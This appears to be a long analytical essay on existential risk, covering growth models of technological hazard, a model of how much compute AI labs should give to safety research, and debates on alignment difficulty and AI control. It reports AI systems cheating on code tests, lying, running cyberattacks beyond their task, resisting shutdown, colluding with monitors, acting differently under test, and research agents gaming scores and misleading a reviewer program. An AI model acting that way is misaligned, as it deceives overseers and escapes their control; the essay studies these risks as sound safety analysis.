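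Faster growth reduces a state risk because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If it passes through a stretch of technology twice as fast, it accumulates half as much risk there. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the case for speed in Aschenbrenner's earlier model in much the same way, as a trade of more danger per year for fewer dangerous years. In the 2024 simulation, a sudden jump ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The hazard is higher just after the jump, so people alive then could easily think the jump was a mistake.

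Growth that never stops but keeps slowing down can also be too slow. With the simulation's values, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for risk to fall quickly enough that its sum over time stays finite.

### When speed itself is dangerous

A halt removes step risk because nobody runs new experiments. Whether speed affects total step risk depends on whether experiments are more dangerous when people run many at once. If each carries the same risk whenever it happens, doubling the pace doubles the hazard but halves the time it lasts, so the total is unchanged. The economist Charles Jones made this assumption in what he called a "Russian roulette" model. But if the hazard rises with the square of the pace, doubling the pace quadruples the hazard for half as long, so total step risk doubles.

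A hypothetical example combines the two kinds of risk. Suppose humanity needs a century of advances at the normal pace to reach lasting safety. Suppose also that the state risk is 0.1 percent a year and that the step hazard rises with the square of the pace.

| Pace | Summed state hazard | Summed step hazard | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.200 | 0.0125 | 19.1% |
| Normal | 0.100 | 0.025 | 11.8% |
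| Double | 0.050 | 0.050 | 9.5% |
| Four times | 0.025 | 0.100 | 11.8% |

The safest growth rate in this case is double the normal one. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes the December 2025 paper's general result that the safest growth rate may be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

2PM's conclusion that people should show caution by steering and never by braking goes further than the result supports. In the table, a society moving at four times the normal pace would cut its risk by slowing to double. A positive best rate rules out stopping for ever, but we would need to know both the current rate and the best one to say whether the world should speed up. In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a planner's safety policy can make more speed tolerable, but the effect of speed on step risk remains ambiguous.

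### Exponents that nobody has measured

Aschenbrenner found no good data on how much the world spends on safety, so he argues indirectly that ε is larger than β. World output grew manyfold over the past century, and the danger from technology seems to have grown manyfold too. Meanwhile, the share of output spent on safety appears to have risen from almost nothing. If danger grew despite a rising share, his formula implies that ε exceeds β. But the growth in danger is a judgement, which he supports by quoting a discussion of the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

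The evidence on r is better but not reassuring. Research in many industries has needed more and more scientists for each advance, which suggests a value near the low end. If r is 0.5, an ε of 0.75 and a β just under 0.5 are enough to make catastrophe unavoidable. Aschenbrenner calls this case surprisingly possible. He concentrates on the world where humanity can survive because he thinks it is more likely and because, he says, no action would change the final outcome in the other one. The second reason may be a good guide to what to work on, but it isn't evidence about which world we live in.

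Most studies estimate that γ is above 1. But these estimates are based on how people invest and how much they work, and people's caution with their own savings may not predict well what governments will pay to prevent extinction.

The exponents may also change. ε would fall if people moved to safer kinds of consumption, as a country does when it replaces coal with solar power. A new safety technology could raise β. Even perfect measurements from the last century would not establish the values for the next one, and the impossibility result holds only if they stay unfavourable forever.

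### How long "eventually" might be

"Catastrophe is certain" means only that it happens eventually, given endless time. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), the forum post where Aschenbrenner introduced his draft, riceissa raised a related doubt. Ord puts the existential risk from human causes over the next century at about 19 percent. Riceissa argued that most of this risk comes from technologies that don't exist yet, so halting growth now might reduce it to between 0.3 and 4 percent.

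Trammell replied that this compared the wrong figures. Ord's estimate includes dangers that arrive later in the century, while today's hazard might be 1 percent per century, mostly from existing weapons and an unstable climate. Stopping growth would then lower that rate only to perhaps 0.8 percent. He made up these numbers to illustrate the point, and he agreed that the model left out the danger of experiments going wrong.

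Both have a point, because they are talking about different periods. Suppose a century of further growth carries Ord's 19 percent risk and then leads to permanent safety. A stagnant world would take about 2,600 years to accumulate the same risk at 0.8 percent per century, or about 500 years at riceissa's upper figure of 4 percent. Someone could reasonably prefer the stagnant world if they care mainly about the next few generations, but not if they care about the next million years.

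The time horizon also changes what the impossibility result implies for safety work. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked whether humanity might still have tens of millions of years left even if extinction is inevitable. If so, extending that time could be very valuable. If the hazard rate is constant, halving it doubles the expected time until the catastrophe. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds with lasting survival are dramatically more valuable, but he agreed that the case deserved more thought. He wrote that if the way economies grow will eventually change, the chance of surviving until then may be what matters.

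### Technology as a single quantity

Faster technological progress reduces state risk in these models partly because all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state this limit explicitly in their 2024 version. Better vaccines and better tools for engineering viruses both count as progress, and advancing the vaccines while holding back the tools may improve safety more than any change in the overall pace.

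In one example, safeguards improve regardless of how fast dangerous technology grows, and after t years they have divided the hazard by (1 + t)². If that technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazard summed over all time is 2 and the chance of lasting survival is about 14 percent. If it grows faster, like (1 + t)^1.5, the sum is infinite and the chance is zero, even though the same acceleration helps in the balanced model.

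Riceissa mentioned a possible real case. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the work of building unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of making AI safe. If he is right, extra money and staff for the whole field would speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work.

Another problem with the 2019 model is that it ties the hazard to consumption. The philosopher David Thorstad objects, according to *Summary*, a digest of one of his papers, that the most worrying risks probably come from advancing technology instead, so a society that consumes less may be no safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and they think it withstands his criticism. But it still assumes that people can reduce the danger of whatever they invent by giving up enough consumption, which might not be true of something like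 a mirror bacterium once it had spread.

### A planner for the whole world

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, made the most damaging criticism. A commenter under leopold's post quotes him as writing that using a single planner means "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A planner for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear arsenals, because it would have no one to fight. It would also have invested enough after earlier coronaviruses to stop COVID-19 early. In reality, a country that pays to reduce a global risk gets only a small part of the benefit, and a country that holds back from a dangerous technology may fear that a rival will use the technology to conquer it. Shulman argues that this fear can drive spending on weapons and risky technology however rich people become.

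Trammell had already suggested extending the 2019 model to compare better international coordination with faster growth. According to the 2024 paper, faster growth can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough, and Shulman considers such failures normal.

A possible defence is that countries' impatience matters more than their division. A large country that valued foreigners as much as its own citizens might pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce the risk, and one that valued all future generations equally might pay thousands of times as much. But patience can make rivalry worse. While the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared that totalitarian rule could last indefinitely.

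Shulman's criticism weakens the model's optimistic result, in which the hazard falls because richer people choose more safety, since governments that fear each other may use the same wealth to build more weapons. It does not undermine the impossibility result, because rivalry would only increase a risk that safety spending already cannot control.

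## How productive must AI safety research be to keep the risk low in the time available?

Shulman objected that a planner for the whole world has no rivals. The economist Li Gan's model, which covers months instead of centuries, includes a rival, but only as a deadline that the leading AI developer must not miss. Gan examines whether a regulator can limit both the danger of advanced AI and the delay in building it, without knowing how much protection a month of safety research provides.

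### One lab and two promises

An AI lab uses its computing power, or compute, to run its models for customers, to build stronger models (capability research), and to make models less likely to cause harm (safety research, such as work on alignment). In Gan's scenario, an unregulated lab gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months.

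The scenario begins when AI can do all of software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Each model speeds up the research that produces the next one, so the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. The catastrophe is an AI takeover, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, and at full speed it has a 75 percent chance of happening in those 18 months. That figure and several others are judgment-based estimates from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026.

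The regulator promises to keep the hazard of takeover from ever exceeding 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three leading companies. It also promises to delay each level of capability by no more than 12 months compared with full-speed development, because a rival could catch up in about a year. An unregulated lab would exceed the hazard limit after 13 months. By the end, its hazard would be 1.20 a month, and a month at that level would carry a 70 percent chance of takeover.

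### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan assumes that safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of every later model. (In the growth models, S stood for a summed hazard.) The stock grows each month by

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = a \times \sigma \times y(s)$$

where σ is 0.086, the knowledge that a month of research adds when safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute. The factor a is the productivity of safety research relative to that assumed value, so a = 0.5 means that the same work produces half as much knowledge. The multiplier y depends on s, the share of compute that goes to safety:

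$$y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{s/0.05}$$

Half of what a lab usually learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because the lab can learn it by studying models already in use. The other half needs compute and has diminishing returns. If the lab moves all its compute into safety research, that research gets 20 times as much compute as usual, but the lab learns only about 2.7 times as fast.

The hazard rate λ is

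$$\lambda = (h + k \times v) \times e^{-S}$$

where h is the current model's state hazard, v is the monthly gain in capability, and k is the step hazard for each unit of that gain. Both h and k rise as models get stronger. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard, whatever it was before. At the assumed productivity, a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

Gan's model assumes that every halving of the hazard takes the same amount of new knowledge. This is more hopeful than Aschenbrenner's assumption. If β is 0.4 in his formula, halving the hazard takes almost six times as many safety goods, and halving it again takes almost six times as many as that. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, later halvings would take longer than Gan's model implies.

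### The minimum productivity

Without any safety knowledge, the last model in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling and enough for a 94 percent chance of takeover within a month. The hazard would have to halve about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling, which requires a stock S of safety knowledge of at least ln 57, or about 4.05.

With all its compute on safety research, the lab adds about 0.236 to S each month. One halving then takes 2.9 months, and the whole stock takes at least 4.05 / 0.236, or 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the 18 of the normal schedule plus the 12 that the deadline allows, so at the assumed productivity there is enough time. At half that productivity it would need more than 34 months, and there is not. The lowest productivity that could work is

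$$a_{\min} = \frac{4.05}{0.236 \times 30} \approx 0.57$$

If the productivity of safety research is below 0.57, the lab can't keep both promises, however it allocates its compute. Pausing, slowing down or doing the research in a different order doesn't help, because the lab must produce the knowledge within 30 months and can't produce it any faster. The calculation assumes that all the compute goes into safety for the entire period, which leaves none for building the models, so a productivity just above 0.57 may still be too low.

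Modest differences in productivity have large effects because productivity is part of an exponent. The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on what 30 months of only safety research could achieve.

| Productivity a | Largest possible cut in hazard | Last model's state hazard after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,170-fold | 0.002 a month |
| 0.57 | 57-fold | 0.049 a month |
| 0.5 | 34-fold | 0.082 a month |
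| 0.25 | 6-fold | 0.48 a month |

At a quarter of the assumed productivity, this effort would remove more than four fifths of the last model's hazard, but the remaining hazard would still be ten times too high. Halving the ceiling requires halving the hazard once more, which raises the minimum productivity only from 0.57 to about 0.67.

### Learning first

Gan then finds a policy that does keep both promises. For a year, the lab puts all its compute into safety research while its models stay at the starting level. It then follows the normal development path, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can do that path's research with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50. The other 87.5 percent stays on safety, and customers get nothing until month 30.

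This policy works if productivity is at least 0.69. At that level, the first year adds 1.96 to S and the next 18 months add 2.78, for a total of 4.74. That is enough to halve the hazard one more time than the 4.05 in the minimum calculation, which counted only the state hazard. The extra halving is needed because a lab that advances at full pace also faces the step hazard, which is equally large in this scenario and so doubles the total hazard. Whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question, since Gan has neither found one nor proved that none exists.

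If safety research has a productivity of 0.69, learning first leaves an 8 percent chance of takeover. Going at full speed leaves a 75 percent chance even at a productivity of 1, and the chance would be higher at 0.69.

The risk is so low partly because, when learning comes first, the hazard reaches its ceiling only at the very end. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, it would add up to 1.48, a cumulative risk of 77 percent. Instead, the lab has only its least dangerous model during the first year, and by the time it builds the most dangerous ones, it already has about nine tenths of the knowledge it will ever have.

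A lab can keep the same two promises and be far less safe if it doesn't learn first. Suppose it develops normally until the hazard reaches the ceiling, then slows down just enough to keep it there and moves the freed compute into safety research. At a productivity of 1, it meets the same deadline, but the takeover risk is 64.5 percent, compared with 2 percent if it learns first. Part of the difference arises because customers keep their 45 percent of compute if the lab develops normally and get none if it learns first. But if the lab learns for a year and then gives safety research just its usual 5 percent, the risk is only 9 percent, although the hazard exceeds the ceiling near the end.

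Pausing early lowers risk more than pausing late, because the knowledge gained can reduce more of the hazard still ahead. If the lab pauses briefly and then resumes the same path, each month of pause lowers the summed hazard by roughly the knowledge gained times the hazard still ahead, minus the state hazard of waiting. At the start, with safety research at its usual share, that is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The benefit falls as the lab advances and turns negative at about month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

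If safety research is weak, slowing down at the ceiling can raise the risk. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the lab that slows down there finishes more than four years late. When Gan rescales the hazard to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent, that lab's risk rises to 95 percent, because the hazard is lower but lasts many more months.

Learning first is safer, but it leaves customers without services for the first two years. Over five years, they lose 13 percent of the services' value. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below 1, the lab could spend only 7.5 months learning before giving customers 39 percent of its compute, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. The risk would then be 8 percent instead of 2, because the shorter plan puts it exactly at the ceiling.

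### Safety research without delay

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same model to ask what a lab can achieve if it takes the extra compute from customers. Capability research keeps its 50 percent of the lab's compute, so every new model arrives on schedule. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

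That budget can raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent for the whole period, which lowers the risk from 75 to 57.7 percent. The risk falls further, to 51 percent, if the lab concentrates the sacrifice at the beginning. Safety then starts with more than a third of the lab's compute, and its share falls back to 5 percent by the time the lab is halfway up the capability range. Taking compute from customers early also sacrifices less, because the lab has less compute then and its models are not yet as good.

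If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. The policy cuts the summed hazard by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 when the starting risk is 75 percent and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25 percent. This is because Gan builds the lower case by scaling down the danger without changing the productivity of safety research. The model therefore doesn't help decide which starting risk is right.

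A larger sacrifice reduces the risk further, but with diminishing returns. If customers lose 69 percent of the value of their services, the risk falls from 75 to 30 percent, but a sixth of that loss already achieves almost two thirds of the cut in summed hazard. If the lab may also slow its capability research, it can cut the risk to 21 percent, or to 14.5 percent if customers could not have used the compute freed when development ends.

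### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast AI will advance and how hard alignment is, and gives its figures "for the sake of example". It does not estimate how productive safety research is. Gan derives an estimate from the group's suggestion that a cap on risk, enforced by outside assessors, could lower the chance of takeover from 75 to around 40 percent.

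Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual safety research and no growth in compute. A 40 percent risk corresponds to a summed hazard of 0.51. The pause adds about 0.02, so the knowledge gained in that year has to shrink the original 1.39 to 0.49. Therefore exp(−12σ) is about 0.356, and σ is 0.086.

This step may well overstate what research can do. The AI Futures Project expects its proposed cap to work partly in other ways, for example by leading companies to withdraw a misbehaving AI, choose safer but less efficient designs or pay for more monitoring. If those measures account for much of the improvement, a month of research achieves less than the model assumes. Gan also finds that σ falls to 0.060 if the pause would lower the risk only to 50 percent. That is 0.70 of the original value, barely above the minimum of 0.69 that learning first needs if the hazards stay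 the same.

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, as Gan says. Researchers can count papers or compare test scores, but neither measures how far the chance of a takeover has fallen. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan takes this as a reason for optimism, but a regulator can't put it into the formula. Even the amount of research is uncertain. According to Gan, Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute comes from a single week of rough labels.

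Some inputs affect the thresholds less than one might expect. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same with a starting risk of 25, 10 or even 5 percent, provided the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the starting risk is 25 percent but the ceiling stays at 0.0492, the same arithmetic lowers the minimum from 0.57 to about 0.35. Extending the full-speed period from 18 to 36 months lowers the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.59.

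The assumption that the danger ends with the last model matters much more. Gan adopts it because an AI of that ability, if still under control, might help align its successors. The companion paper also includes a case in which the last model remains just as dangerous, except as continuing research adds protection. The risk is then 99.98 percent at full speed and 99.25 percent with a constant safety share of 14.5 percent. If only a quarter of the state hazard persists, the same policy lowers the risk from 96 to 85 percent.

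The model also assumes that the lab obeys the rules, that outside assessors can measure the hazard, and that the rival never reacts. Gan has written separate papers on competing labs and on agreements between countries.

### Does knowledge from weak models protect strong ones?

The strategy of learning first depends on lessons from the lab's weakest model still applying to its strongest. Gan tests this by letting knowledge fade as capability rises, so that half of the S gained at the start is left at the end. Because the hazard falls exponentially as S rises, methods that would have cut it a hundredfold now cut it only tenfold.

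| What happens to safety knowledge | Minimum productivity for any policy | Productivity that learning first needs |
|---|---|---|
| All of it carries over | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Half of it carries over | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| All of it carries over, and research becomes three times as productive by the end | 0.22 | 0.64 |

If half the knowledge fades, learning first keeps both promises only when productivity is at least 1.07, which is above the assumed value of 1. No other policy is known to keep them, though nobody has shown that they are impossible to keep when productivity is above 0.49. This lower minimum doesn't mean that the task has become easier, because the calculation ignores fading and Gan readjusts the hazard in each version to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

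Safety research could be done later, on models closer to the dangerous ones. The AI Futures Project argues that time late in the process is more valuable, partly because smarter AIs can help with alignment. Gan compares 12-month pauses that start at different dates and move the capability compute into safety research. If all knowledge carries over, the best time to pause is the very beginning, even if research becomes three times as productive along the way. Pausing then lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If half the knowledge fades, the best start moves to month 2, but waiting until then brings almost no gain. A much later start is better only if half the knowledge fades and research also becomes three times as productive. The best start is then month 9, and the pause leaves a risk of 27 percent instead of 30.

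Fading knowledge therefore affects the risk more than the timing of the pause does. It roughly doubles the risk that remains after an immediate pause, from 15 to about 31 percent, while choosing the best date lowers that risk by at most three percentage points. None of these pauses keeps the hazard below 0.0492 a month either. With fading knowledge and increasingly productive research, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to do so, almost three times as long as the deadline allows.

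The figure of one half is only an illustration, and in these tests the knowledge fades gradually. A safety method might instead work on every model up to some level of ability and fail completely above it. If that happened to all of the lab's methods at the last step, S would drop to zero and the state hazard would return to 2.82 a month, however productive the earlier research had been.

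## How hard is AI alignment, and can more research overcome the difficulty?

AI researchers disagree about how likely it is that every safety method will fail once models become capable enough. Some think today's alignment methods are close to sufficient, while others think no research programme could make it safe to build AI far more capable than people. These views lead to very different ideas of what a best effort would be.

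### Three scenarios

*Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes three scenarios for how hard alignment could be. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely sufficient, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The main remaining dangers are misuse and side effects such as job losses and shifts of power between countries. In the intermediate scenario, advanced AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system broadly more intelligent than they are, or dictate its values, so they must not build one.

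If the optimistic scenario is true, companies' present efforts will probably be enough for alignment, and more alignment research would change little. The gap between humanity's expected effort and its best effort matters most in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment research can't succeed, but humanity's best effort still might, because people could agree not to build the dangerous systems. As with mirror bacteria, nearly all the hope would then lie in preventing superintelligence from being created. Safety research would still be useful because its failures could convince governments that the danger is real. Anthropic wrote that in this scenario its role would be to collect such evidence and sound the alarm.

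It is hard to tell which scenario is true because, as Anthropic warned, the most pessimistic ones might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds a very powerful system. Suppose today's models had a 90 percent chance of behaving well in the optimistic scenario and an 80 percent chance in the pessimistic one. Someone who thought the scenarios equally likely and then saw the models behave well should raise the probability of the optimistic one only from 50 to about 53 percent.

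Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has since written in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Some early results had worried him when companies began to use much more reinforcement learning. One Claude model, for instance, often cheated on the tests for its code, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Another Anthropic researcher writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are fairly well aligned, but expects the hardest parts of the problem to come later, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

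Anthropic's head has become more worried about running out of time. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail, and he called the idea that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had concluded that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his two reasons. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, AI agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His view fits the intermediate scenario but adds a time limit, though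 his company sells the models he is assessing.

### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who like sweet food and invent contraceptives. They argue that a highly capable system with unintended goals would have reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, almost whatever the goals were, and that it would succeed if it were far more capable than people.

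Engineers usually correct this sort of fault by trial and error. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers can survive their mistakes only before any AI could overpower humanity, and that the method they develop by then has to work on the first AI that could. Engineers likewise can't repair most space probes after launch, a nuclear reaction can run away faster than its operators can react, and people defending a computer have to close every gap an attacker might find. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment combines all these difficulties, and that researchers understand AI much less well than engineers understand probes and reactors.

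The two authors want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, through a treaty and controls on advanced chips. So they think humanity's best effort could succeed, but that it would be misdirected if it went into aligning a superintelligence that companies were racing to build.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, had answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. Models too weak to take over can already deceive people, cheat on tests and attack computers without permission, and researchers can study why.

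Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, partly because the crew of Apollo 10 had flown almost the whole mission two months earlier, descending to about 15 kilometres above the surface. A first attempt can therefore succeed if nearly all of it has been rehearsed. Rehearsals may be less informative for AI, because an AI might behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

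Another reply is that no fixed level of capability separates harmless systems from dangerous ones. An AI that could overpower a world with poor computer security might fail in one where other AIs monitor it and companies have fixed their weakest systems. If each generation of AI helps people prepare for the next, the world faces many smaller tests instead of a single large one. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the monitoring systems may have the same flaw as the system they watch, or may cooperate with it. There would also still be a first occasion when a takeover could succeed.

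Much of this dispute depends on how closely the last harmless system resembles the first dangerous one. If they are similar, research on the harmless system should mostly apply to the dangerous one. Fast progress makes this less likely, because companies may build several generations of systems before anyone has studied the first. This is one reason someone who rejects the one-try argument, as Amodei apparently does, may still want to slow down.

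### Can a proof rule out safe AI?

Some researchers claim that the alignment problem has no solution. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that people can't fully control an AI more capable than themselves. He says they could not predict all its decisions, understand its full explanations or verify that its code has no errors. He also gives the example of an AI ordered to disobey, which would be disobeying if it obeyed and obeying if it disobeyed. This contradiction shows that no system can carry out every possible order, but not that every system is dangerous.

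A more formal argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues use this result in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) to show that no program can always tell whether another program will harm people.

The proof assumes that a perfect harm checker exists and derives a contradiction. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that first simulates P on x, closed off from the world, and then does something harmful if the simulation finishes. The new program harms people exactly when P stops on x. The harm checker could therefore answer Turing's question for any P and x, which is impossible, so no perfect harm checker exists. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this kind of result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that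 all programs have or that none has.

The proof rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. It doesn't rule out showing that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that prints a zero and stops clearly won't take over the world. A checker could also answer "don't know", and developers could run only the programs it approves, giving up the rest, including many that would have been safe. Similarly, airlines can choose safe aircraft without a test that correctly judges every imaginable machine.

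People have proved things about complicated programs. In 2009, for example, a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment problem* (2025), Melo and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, in which developers would build a system from parts with proven properties and design it so that it always stops.

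A proof of safety for today's largest language models is far out of reach for practical reasons, not because of Turing's theorem. A model that accepts at most 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could check its response to each, but there are about 10^5000 of them. Researchers also lack a mathematical definition of harm to people and a model of the world precise enough to derive the effects of an AI's actions.

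Yampolskiy's argument about time is better. A system that must never fail, however long it runs, has to meet a standard that no complicated machine has met. If its chance of failing each year stayed constant, however low, it would eventually fail. But the remaining risk can be low without perfect control, and the yearly chance of failure could fall as people and their AI systems learn more.

### Safety through ordinary engineering

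Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats misalignment as a problem that engineers can reduce with several imperfect defences. The first is to train models to have the right goals, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult to judge alone. The second, which researchers call AI control, is to limit the harm a misaligned model can do if the first fails. Companies would restrict the model's access to important systems, monitor its actions and stop it when it does something suspicious.

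The DeepMind researchers state their main assumptions. They expect developers to continue with roughly the current methods, so today's research will stay relevant. They also expect that gradual increases in computing power and research effort won't cause a large, sudden jump in capability, so companies can test their defences on slightly weaker models first. They accept that AI may become more capable than people and speed up its own development, and they don't assume that there is plenty of time.

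In his 2025 essays *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes safe situations, in which an AI has no real chance to escape human control, from dangerous ones, in which it does. Researchers can train and test the AI in safe situations, make sure that it isn't pretending to be aligned, and study how its behaviour carries over to new conditions. It then has to behave well in dangerous situations, where it hasn't been tested. Carlsmith therefore accepts part of the one-try argument, but he thinks the task is smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest because the AI doesn't need perfect human values. It needs to follow instructions and refuse to seize power in the situations that actually arise, and an AI with quite alien motives might do that.

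Carlsmith also hopes that AI systems will do much of the safety research themselves. There may be a period when they can greatly speed up this research but can't yet take over, and people would have to use that period to work on safety.

Both plans depend on people being able to tell whether an AI's behaviour and work are good. If a model can deceive its evaluators, amplified oversight may reward the deception, and the monitors may miss the same model's harmful actions. DeepMind's two defences could then fail together, as war can weaken several layers of protection at once. The plans also depend on companies having enough time and choosing to use it for safety. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike says that a solvable problem can still be unsolved, and that somebody has to keep doing the work. In the same article, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI control researcher, describes the risk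 as "very elastic to how much people try".

### What automated researchers can fix

AI systems can already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, power seeking, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which here means giving up a true answer because the user believes something else.

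For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their findings. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

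Each fault had three to five tests. On each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the new method had closed:

$$\text{fraction closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A rise from 60 to 80 percent, for example, closes half the distance to 100 percent. They combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

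The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top-ranked methods also improved the models on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 scored attempts. But the ability to make many attempts quickly is a large part of what automated research offers. An agent cost about $4 an hour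 to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost roughly $960, not counting the processors that trained the models. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

Human guidance didn't help either. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea scored about the same as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues also tested a situation closer to the one Carlsmith has in mind, where one AI helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 percent in an audit of all ten faults. The version that Anthropic released after full training scored 72 percent.

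These results are good evidence that more research can reduce known faults quickly and cheaply, but they don't provide the productivity figure that Gan's model needs.

### Failures without a test

The agents improved because they received a score after every attempt. Chen and colleagues point out that without a test, agents have nothing to improve against. A fault may lack a test because it is new in the most advanced models, or because it seemed too minor to measure in weaker ones. Other faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so an experiment on them would take days instead of half an hour. Safety research might then fall behind capability research, where results are easier to get.

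Suppose a new model brings a summed hazard of 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from faults that existing tests measure and 0.2 from faults that nobody has thought to test for. The cumulative risk is about 39 percent. If automated researchers remove all the measurable hazard, about 18 percent remains. Making the researchers ten times faster would bring the risk down to 18 percent sooner but would not reduce it further.

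Training could also hide a fault instead of removing it. A model whose goal is to pass its tests may give the same answers as one whose goal is to behave well, so a method chosen for its test scores may favour either. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger with unseen tests and open-ended conversations, and for their larger models they rejected methods that made the model more likely to recognise a test. They did not check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies make models more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more generally that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

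The automated researchers can misbehave too. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. An AI that tried harder to avoid detection might have been caught less often, and the monitors' count excludes any cheating they missed.

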